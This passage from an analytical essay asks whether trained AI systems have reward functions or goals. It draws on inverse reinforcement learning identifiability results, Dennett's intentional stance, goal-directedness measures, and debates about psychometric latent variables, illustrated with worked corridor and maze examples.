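Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant, provided that the agents' discounts or environments differ enough. Suppose that one agent has a discount of 0, so it considers only the next reward. Under the original corridor reward, it is indifferent in cell 3, where both moves give a reward of 0. Under the shaped reward, it goes right to avoid losing 0.171. Its behaviour in cell 3 therefore distinguishes the two rewards, which are indistinguishable at a discount of 0.9.

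These results depend on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh's agent is perfectly optimal, and its reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues' agents are optimal in the soft sense, with a known noise level, and their reward depends on the state and action. Both results assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes and that the agent plans correctly for the new environment. But a trained network may ignore a new door simply because it has never encountered one. It is also unclear how to change a trained network's discount, if it has one.

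The form of the reward also affects what behaviour can settle. If the reward may depend on where a move leads, shaping remains undetectable in every environment with the same discount, because the potentials cancel whatever the map looks like. If it may depend on the action, the method of Cao and colleagues can return a unique reward for a system that has no goals. Suppose a version of the lookup network goes right with probability 0.99 in every cell of every environment. By the theorem, λ ln π(a|s) is the only reward that fits it everywhere, up to a constant, but this reward only restates the policy. If rewards depend on the state alone, as in Amin and Singh's setting, only a constant reward would fit a network that always goes right, once the environments varied enough.

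Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may not transfer to another. "1 for entering cell 5 by any route" and "1 for entering cell 5 from cell 4" lead to the same choices in the original corridor. Once the builder adds the door from cell 1 to cell 5, an agent in cell 2 will turn back under the first reward and carry on under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if moves lead somewhere new, a reward that depends on the destination can be almost anything and still fit the old data. However, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

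### Separating a reward from a flawed planner

All of this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skills and biases. We observe only the resulting policy.

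Any reward is then compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. An agent that always goes right in the corridor could have:

- a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and a competent planner;
- a reward of −1 for entering cell 5 and a planner that always does the worst thing possible;
- a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that goes right whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for each move it in fact makes and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.

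More environments cannot settle the matter, because we can construct such pairs for the agent's behaviour in all of them together.

Choosing the simplest pair is not a reliable way to find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. Applying a pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs on the list take only a few lines to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so we also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

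A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is a conjecture. Their argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could give the correct pair the shortest code. Still, the minus signs are enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as rational behaviour, and that people must already share some, because they often agree about what others want.

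*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the paper, contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, an engineer can use either one. But someone who wants to help a person would act very differently depending on whether the person had a certain reward or its opposite.

For a trained network, we can settle the sign of a stored number by learning how the network uses it. If a network stores −1 for cell 5 and picks the action with the lowest total, its internal objective ranks cell 5 highest, and we would call the stored number a cost. Mistakes are harder to interpret, because we can't identify their cause from the network's moves alone. A network that turns left in cell 2 might rank outcomes differently than we expected, or it might have the expected ranking and calculate badly.

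### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a planner, usually a noisily optimal one, and hope that it is close enough. To test whether it is, we need a way to tell when two rewards are close. Nearly equal rewards, such as 0.001 and −0.001 for entering cell 5, can make opposite policies optimal, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares how rewards rank policies. It proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution.

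*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance based on this idea and finds that very small errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong discount or a wrong belief about where actions lead can be serious, but a wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

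The corridor shows why the discount matters. Suppose we add 10 to the reward for every move from cell 1. An agent that looks ahead would push against the wall there forever to keep collecting the extra reward. If we wrongly assume that the agent cares only about its next reward, we would expect its behaviour to stay the same, because the difference in reward between the two moves from cell 1 hasn't changed. We would then fail to rule out the altered reward from our data.

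*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the model of the agent is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. The method may therefore give no sign of the error. This is a particular concern for language models, since nobody knows what discount on future reward, if any, their choices reflect.

### Not unique, therefore not real?

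A reward can be real even if many others fit the behaviour equally well, just as temperature is real even though we can measure it on different scales. Temperatures of 20, 30 and 50 degrees Celsius are 68, 86 and 122 degrees Fahrenheit. The zero and the unit of each scale are conventions, so it is meaningless to say that 50 degrees Celsius is two and a half times as hot as 20. But the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales, so that ratio is a fact about the things we measured.

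The returns of whole policies work the same way. Starting from cell 1, the return is 0.729 for always going right, about 0.275 for tossing a coin at every move, and 0 for never leaving the cell. With the shaped reward, these returns become 0, −0.454 and −0.729. Under both rewards, the advantage over staying put is about 2.65 times as large for always going right as for tossing a coin.

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour can differ by more than their zero and unit, unlike temperature scales. In cell 3, the two moves have the same reward under the original function but differ by 0.171 under the shaped one, so even ratios of differences can change. The choice of zero can also affect behaviour if the agent can decide when an episode ends. If we add 0.2 to the reward for every move, finishing from cell 4 is worth 1.2, but walking back and forth forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the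 agent would never finish. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* accordingly treats adding a constant as harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

We can therefore test a statement about a reward by asking whether it stays true under every change to the reward that the data allow. "Going right from cell 3 is better than going left" passes even if we have seen only optimal behaviour. "A wrong turn in cell 4 lowers the return more than one in cell 3, in the ratio 10 to 9" passes if we have seen noisy choices and have the right model of the noise. Behaviour can support statements like these, and they could be facts about the agent. "Entering cell 5 is rewarding in itself" and "cell 4 is worth more than cell 1" both fail, because the shaped reward makes them false without changing any of the agent's choices.

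A statement that fails may still be true of a network's internals. Temperature is different, because nothing in a pan of water makes Celsius rather than Fahrenheit the correct scale. One planning network could store a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, and another could store the penalties from the shaped table. They would make the same moves, so we would have to look inside each network to find out which reward it uses.

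## Goals as descriptions that predict behaviour

On one influential view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour better by assuming the goal than by using a rival description, so we do not have to look inside the system to find out whether it has one. The reward descriptions that fit any policy fail this test, because we have to know what the system does before we can write them down.

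### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view over several decades. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. The intentional stance works well for chess computers. A player usually has many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are reasonable, so assuming that the computer wants to win rules out most of the others.

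Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He does not include every object whose behaviour fits such a description. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but Dennett points out that this gives us no new predictions. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

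Dennett argues that a system's goals don't depend on how clever its observers are. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman answers the phone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour, bringing his boss and a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, a Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the drive. If the Martians never thought in terms of beliefs and desires, they would miss a pattern that is really there.

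Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes this idea of a pattern more precise. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description. One example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in which five black bars show through random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can still describe the bars and the errors in about 730 bits. If half are wrong, describing the bars no longer makes the description any shorter.

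Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. One might bet on a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other on a complicated pattern with few, and both could get rich. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the true pattern. This is reasonable if they only want to keep winning the same kind of bets, but it is less helpful if we want to know how a system will behave in a new situation where the two patterns lead to different predictions.

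The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce orderly behaviour even if none of them contains the order. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but these are not written down anywhere in the bird. Dennett's account therefore supports the predictive reading of "it has a reward function", while Fodor's requirement is closer to the readings about the inside of the network.

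### Utility functions in economics

Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and an apple over a cherry. We can give each fruit a utility equal to the number of fruits they pick it over: 2 for the apple, 1 for the banana and 0 for the cherry. This person always picks the fruit with the higher utility. But if they picked the cherry over the apple, no utility function would fit, because the apple would need a higher utility than the banana, the banana a higher utility than the cherry, and the cherry a higher utility than the apple.

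A representation theorem states which conditions choices must meet for a utility function to fit them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous one in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility. The choices determine the utilities except for the zero point and unit of the scale.

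Some choices break the conditions, so learning that someone's choices meet them is informative. But whether choices meet the conditions depends on how we describe the options. If "a cherry instead of an apple" and "a cherry instead of a banana" count as different options, the choices are no longer circular and we can find a utility function for them again.

Behaviourists in economics treat a person's utility function as only a summary of consistent choices. Mentalists think it represents a state of mind that explains those choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended mentalism in a 2016 article, *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories refer to them. If the best theories of choice refer to preferences, economists have the same kind of reason to accept that preferences exist. Dietrich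 and List also reject replacing preferences with descriptions of brain processes, so they do not require a preference to correspond to any particular structure in the brain.

The dispute affects what counts as an explanation. If "the apple has a higher utility" just means that the person would choose the apple, then it cannot explain why they chose it. Similarly, if we inferred that cell 5 has a reward of 1 by watching the lookup network go right, then that reward cannot explain why the network goes right.

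### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically even though only one of them was intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. The number of possible conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's replies are sensible. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next reply. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

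The lookup network is a small version of Block's machine. It failed when a builder added a door to the corridor, but a larger table could cover every arrangement of doors. A corridor of five cells has six pairs of cells that are not neighbours, so it has 64 arrangements. With one entry for each of the four cells where the network must choose, the table needs 256 entries. A corridor of 20 cells has 171 such pairs and about 3 × 10⁵¹ arrangements. No computer could store that table, but the planning network would need only a map and a short calculation.

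One reply to Block is therefore that his machine is possible in principle but no system we meet could work that way. Dennett makes a related point about thermostats. A simple thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank. One that could also recognise shivering people, buy fuel and check the weather stripping would need much more complicated machinery, which would suit hardly any other job. He concludes that we can indirectly learn a lot about a system's internals from the predictive test.

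This reply works against giant tables, but a system could also use a modest number of rules or habits that cover many situations. Behaving well in a wide range of new situations is good evidence that a system isn't looking up every answer, but weaker evidence that it ranks outcomes. Block's conceptual point also still holds, because a giant table, if someone built one, would pass the predictive test as easily as the planning network.

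### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them after watching the system. If the observed moves have probability P_a under the agent descriptions and P_d under the device descriptions, then

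P(agent) = P_a / (P_a + P_d)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions predicted each move from the previous one and from what was directly in front of the triangle. The scores below are the negative logarithms of P_d and P_a, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score |
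|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (agent has a single goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (agent may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The random triangle comes out as a device, but guessing each move with equal probability would have scored 138.6, so neither kind of description fits it. The last two rows concern the same moves. The triangle looks like a device if the agent descriptions allow only one goal, and like an agent if they allow a change of goal, because the calculation can compare only the descriptions it is given.

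With only four goals to choose from, nobody could invent a goal to fit the path after seeing it. Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing all computable descriptions and giving shorter ones more weight. But a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which makes an agent less likely to count as a device.

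One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. They therefore think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards the network, although it only reacts to the current position. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimizer unless it searched internally, so the same network can meet one definition and not the other.

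### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone does not tell us how often the system will succeed, so they consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy gives each option d a probability proportional to exp(β × U(d)), where U(d) is its expected utility. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β increases, the better options become more likely. With n options, the measure is

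MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

We average over the choices the system actually makes. If it makes several decisions, we add up the terms and use the same β for all of them.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this option a probability of 0.8, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

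0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

This is the same kind of saving as in Dennett's picture of dots. If a fifth of the dots didn't match the bars, knowing about the bars would save 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) per dot.

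Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

To exclude trivial goals, the user of the measure chooses what the goal may be about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the goal could be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would receive the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

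They also ran experiments in a small grid world with a cliff. When they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier, because more policies could reach it by accident. But when they searched for the utility function with the highest score, that score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal they had used to compute the policy.

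The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. In the original corridor, the lookup network and the planning network have the same score for any goal, because they make the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might separate true goals from spurious ones by intervening on a system's environment. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. *Discovering Agents* explains that a rock might happen to be the perfect size for blocking a pipe, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

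### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. In some of their examples, the system cannot affect whether the goal is achieved. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that is looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score is 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in these cases, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

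This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues already treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A test that could not have revealed the goal should give a score of 0. We could learn more by putting cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They suggest that whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we model its choices. If the goal concerns only where the mouse ends up, both options have the same utility, so every β gives the same random prediction and the formula gives a score of 0. The modeller's choices matter only if the goal can also include the route.

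A more serious problem is deciding how specific a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but the goal could always include another condition that we haven't tested. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as the score for the later one. This makes the problem worse, because an agent that pursues an outcome set for next week will seem at least as goal-directed about whatever it has to bring about tomorrow to achieve it. We therefore can't use the measure to distinguish the end from the means.

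Dennett would probably accept that there is sometimes no fact about which of two nearly equivalent goals a system has. That seems right for the mouse if the two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation. But if they would lead to different behaviour in some situation, there is a fact about what the mouse would do there, even if we have not yet observed it.

The third objection is that the result depends on the formal model. MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The modeller must then decide, for instance, whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations quickly become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

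Even so, the score is not arbitrary, because once we fix the goal, the rival predictions and the situations, it is a matter of fact which prediction does better. The switching triangle shows that changing the rival predictions can reverse the result, so a claim about a system's goals should state which rivals it has beaten. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear.

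They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside networks, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because the weights determine everything a network does and so must contain the information about its task. The experiment shows only that the classifier could not extract that information.

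### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's training history predicts its goals in new environments. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The pairs included colours and shapes that had never been training goals. The main analysis covers 298 agents, some of which had also seen distracting objects during training.

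The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The training did not require this consistency, because each stage rewarded an agent only for reaching one particular object and did not determine how it would choose between two unfamiliar ones.

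Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young devised a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten latent variables, one for each colour and shape, and calculates the value of any object from them. It then simulates training by adjusting these variables so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its training goal. Another 57 numbers, shared by all agents and fitted to the observed choices, specify such things as how easily agents learn to value each feature. The simulation never uses the weights of the trained networks, which have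 4.8 million parameters each.

The table compares the full method with simpler ones. The loss is the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, so 0 would be perfect.

| Method | Loss on held-out training histories | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
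| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The methods were fitted to all the data, so the percentages do not measure accuracy on new agents. Random guessing would be right half the time. Brown and Young list the last method's accuracy as 0% only because it never predicts a preference. When they ignored how often agents reached neither object, the full method's accuracy was 79.0%.

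The losses are better evidence, because two of the columns are for agents that the methods were not fitted to. The full method's loss hardly rose on held-out training histories, and the method also predicted two-stage agents after being fitted only to one-stage agents. For comparison, fitting a separate score to every agent and object gave a loss of 0.092, but it required 7,152 numbers and the agents' own choices. The method that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full method on held-out histories.

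On the predictive reading, this is a clear success. By Dennett's standard, Brown and Young have found a real pattern, since 57 numbers and the training histories account for much of the variation in some 82,000 sets of observed choices. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay by jbkjr (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that if agency just means that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour, we still need to know why it does. Brown and Young's method partly answers this by identifying which training produces which preferences.

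But they inferred the latent variables from behaviour and did not look for them in the networks. The ten numbers are not unique, because different combinations of latent variables and fitted numbers give the same predictions. Brown and Young have to restrict the form of the fitted numbers to choose one combination. An agent could also make these choices with one circuit that steers towards crosses and another that steers towards red things, without calculating how much a red cross is worth.

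## Latent constructs in psychometrics: causes, summaries and conventions

Inferring latent variables from behaviour, as Brown and Young did, is an old practice in psychology. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they give people tests, examine how the scores correlate, and infer a quantity that would account for the pattern. Researchers in psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, have therefore long disputed whether this quantity is a cause of the scores, a summary of them, or just a convenient way of talking. A reward function inferred from a network's behaviour could also be any of these.

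### One factor behind several scores

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that every mental test score depends partly on a general factor, g, and partly on something specific to the test. If we rescale all scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part eᵢ is independent of g and of the specific parts of the other tests. Since two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have these correlations:

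| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

Spearman could check the model without knowing the loadings. We can split four tests into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The three products, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, all equal 0.168 because each is the product of all four loadings. If tests 1 and 2 also required a large vocabulary, their correlation would be higher than 0.56 and the products would no longer match.

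Among people with the same g, only the specific parts of their scores vary, so the scores are uncorrelated. Psychometricians call this local independence, meaning that the observed variables are independent once we hold the latent variable fixed. Holding a common cause fixed makes its effects independent in the same way. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom gives the example of smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. The two are correlated in the whole population, but among smokers, yellow fingers are no longer a sign of cancer.

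### The same correlations from many small causes

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. In Thomson's model, the mind contains many small, independent causes, which he called bonds. He left open what they were. Some might be inherited, and others might be habits or pieces of information. Each test draws on some of the bonds, and the score is their sum.

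Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, each with a variance of 1 across people, and the four tests draw on a random 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. Test 1 then uses 6,400 bonds and test 2 uses 4,900. If the draws are independent, we expect the tests to share 64% of 49% of the bonds, or 3,136. The covariance of the two scores is the number of shared bonds, and the variance of each score is the number of bonds it uses, so the expected correlation is

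3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of g's* that, in general, the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two proportions. The square roots of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so all six expected correlations are the same as in Spearman's model. Yet this model has no general cause. All four tests share about 280 of the bonds, but each shared bond is as small as any other bond.

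The actual correlations depend on which bonds each test happens to draw. With enough bonds, they are almost certain to come as close as we like to those of a factor model, according to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but have radically different implications for how the brain works.

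Tredoux objects that Thomson only cut g into pieces and did not get rid of it. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is a small general ability, and the proportions play the same role as Spearman's loadings. The objection has some merit, because the total of all 10,000 bonds meets the statistical definition of g. This total correlates 0.8 with test 1, 0.7 with test 2, 0.6 with test 3 and 0.5 with test 4, and we expect the four scores to be uncorrelated among people with the same total. But nothing in the mind has to calculate, store or use this total, so the two models still differ on whether g is a single quantity that produces the scores or a sum that an observer could calculate from many quantities.

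Shalizi argues that the correlations do not show that there has to be a single predominant common cause. He does not offer a model of this kind as a serious account of how thought works. *g a statistical myth* quotes his argument and replies that it would be stronger if it came with a credible theory of thought that fits the data and contains nothing like g. That is a reasonable demand for minds, but in trained networks it is easy to see how a large number of small causes could arise, because training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions.

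Suppose researchers train several hundred agents to collect coins and count how many each collects in four kinds of maze. The counts have the correlations in the table, so the researchers infer a single quantity, the value each agent places on coins. But each agent might instead contain thousands of heuristics, such as turning towards yellow things, following the left wall or leaving dead ends. If the strength of each heuristic varies independently from agent to agent, and the kinds of maze draw on overlapping sets of heuristics, the correlations will be about the same. The inferred value would also help predict an agent's count in a fifth kind of maze that draws on the same heuristics. The inference would therefore succeed on the predictive reading, even though no agent contained a value for coins.

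Intervening can distinguish the two models, but only if we know what we have changed. In Spearman's model, raising g by one standard deviation raises the four scores by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. In Thomson's model, raising one bond by one standard deviation raises the score on test 1 by at most 1/80 of a standard deviation. But raising every bond by a hundredth of a standard deviation raises the four scores by the same amounts as raising g does in Spearman's model. An intervention that slightly changes thousands of things in a network could therefore look like a change to a single quantity.

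Shalizi's notes suggest another possible check. If a single factor, g, determines people's expected scores on four tests, those scores lie on a line in four-dimensional space, with one point for each value of g. With thousands of bonds, the scores need not lie on a line. Chance errors blur the line, but with a network we could average out the errors by repeating each test many times. We would still need to interpret the result carefully, because a lasting skill that helped with only one test would also move the averages off the line.

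### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl introduced the terms "intervening variable" and "hypothetical construct" for two ways of using a psychological concept, a history described in *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023). An intervening variable is a function that relates observable things to one another. For example, a hungry animal pulls harder towards food as it gets closer, and the approach gradient is simply this relation between distance and force. A hypothetical construct has "surplus meaning" because it refers to something beyond the observations that is supposed to explain them.

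The same word can refer to a pattern of behaviour or to its cause. An animal that has received both food and electric shocks at the same place may walk towards it, turn back when it gets close, and then approach again. "Ambivalence" can mean this pattern of movement or an internal process that produces it. If it means the pattern, it cannot explain why the animal turned back.

A reward description is an intervening variable because it only relates situations to actions. The implicit reward of a language model is also an intervening variable, because we calculate it from the model's action probabilities. An internal objective is a hypothetical construct, so we need evidence for its surplus meaning, which is what it claims beyond the relation between situations and actions.

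*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to gather such evidence when no single observation can serve as the standard for what a test measures. A construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. At least some of these laws must involve observations, so that claims about the construct can be shown to be wrong.

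In their example, a test might measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair students' thinking, 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. Ambitious students would also sweat at the news of a failed exam, so the test might instead measure academic ambition. We would then expect its scores to correlate with students' social class, career aims and values, but these correlations are negligible, so this explanation is unlikely.

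Psychologists now call these two kinds of evidence convergent and discriminant validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not track things that should be unrelated to the construct. If the agents in the mazes value coins, the ones that collect the most should also take longer detours and give up more of other objects to get coins. Their coin counts should not depend on how fast they move when there are no coins, or on how much they like yellow objects in general. Without the discriminant checks, we could mistake fast agents for agents that value coins.

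Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students often get a mathematics question wrong because they misread it, the test partly measures reading. With a network, we can look at the computation that leads to a choice.

The name we give to a factor is a further hypothesis. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test with seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate, while three others, including reaction time, do not. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but has to reconsider that interpretation when a block puzzle explained entirely in mime also depends strongly on the factor. Similarly, a factor we call "valuing coins" might turn out to affect how agents behave in mazes without coins.

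### Reflective, formative and network models

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) contrasts two ways to connect a latent variable to observations. In a reflective model, the observations depend on the latent variable. For example, dominant people are more likely to agree that they would make a good military leader. In a formative model, the latent variable depends on the observations. For example, income, education and neighbourhood make up a person's socioeconomic status, so a pay rise increases their status rather than resulting from it.

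In a network model, the observed variables affect one another, and there need not be a latent variable. For example, people who sleep badly become tired, and tired people may sleep more than usual. "Depression" is then a label for a group of connected symptoms, and a questionnaire measures depression if it covers the right symptoms.

| Model | Relation to the observations | Example | What a network's "reward" would be |
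|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | The latent variable produces them | Dominance | A quantity inside the network that produces its choices |
| Formative | They make up the latent variable | Socioeconomic status | A score that researchers calculate from its choices |
| Network | They affect one another | Depression | A label for choices that affect one another |

The network model could apply to a language model that answers many questions in the same conversation. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next, which could make later answers more consistent with earlier ones. Researchers might then infer a stable preference that did not exist before the first answer. They can rule this out by starting a new conversation for each question.

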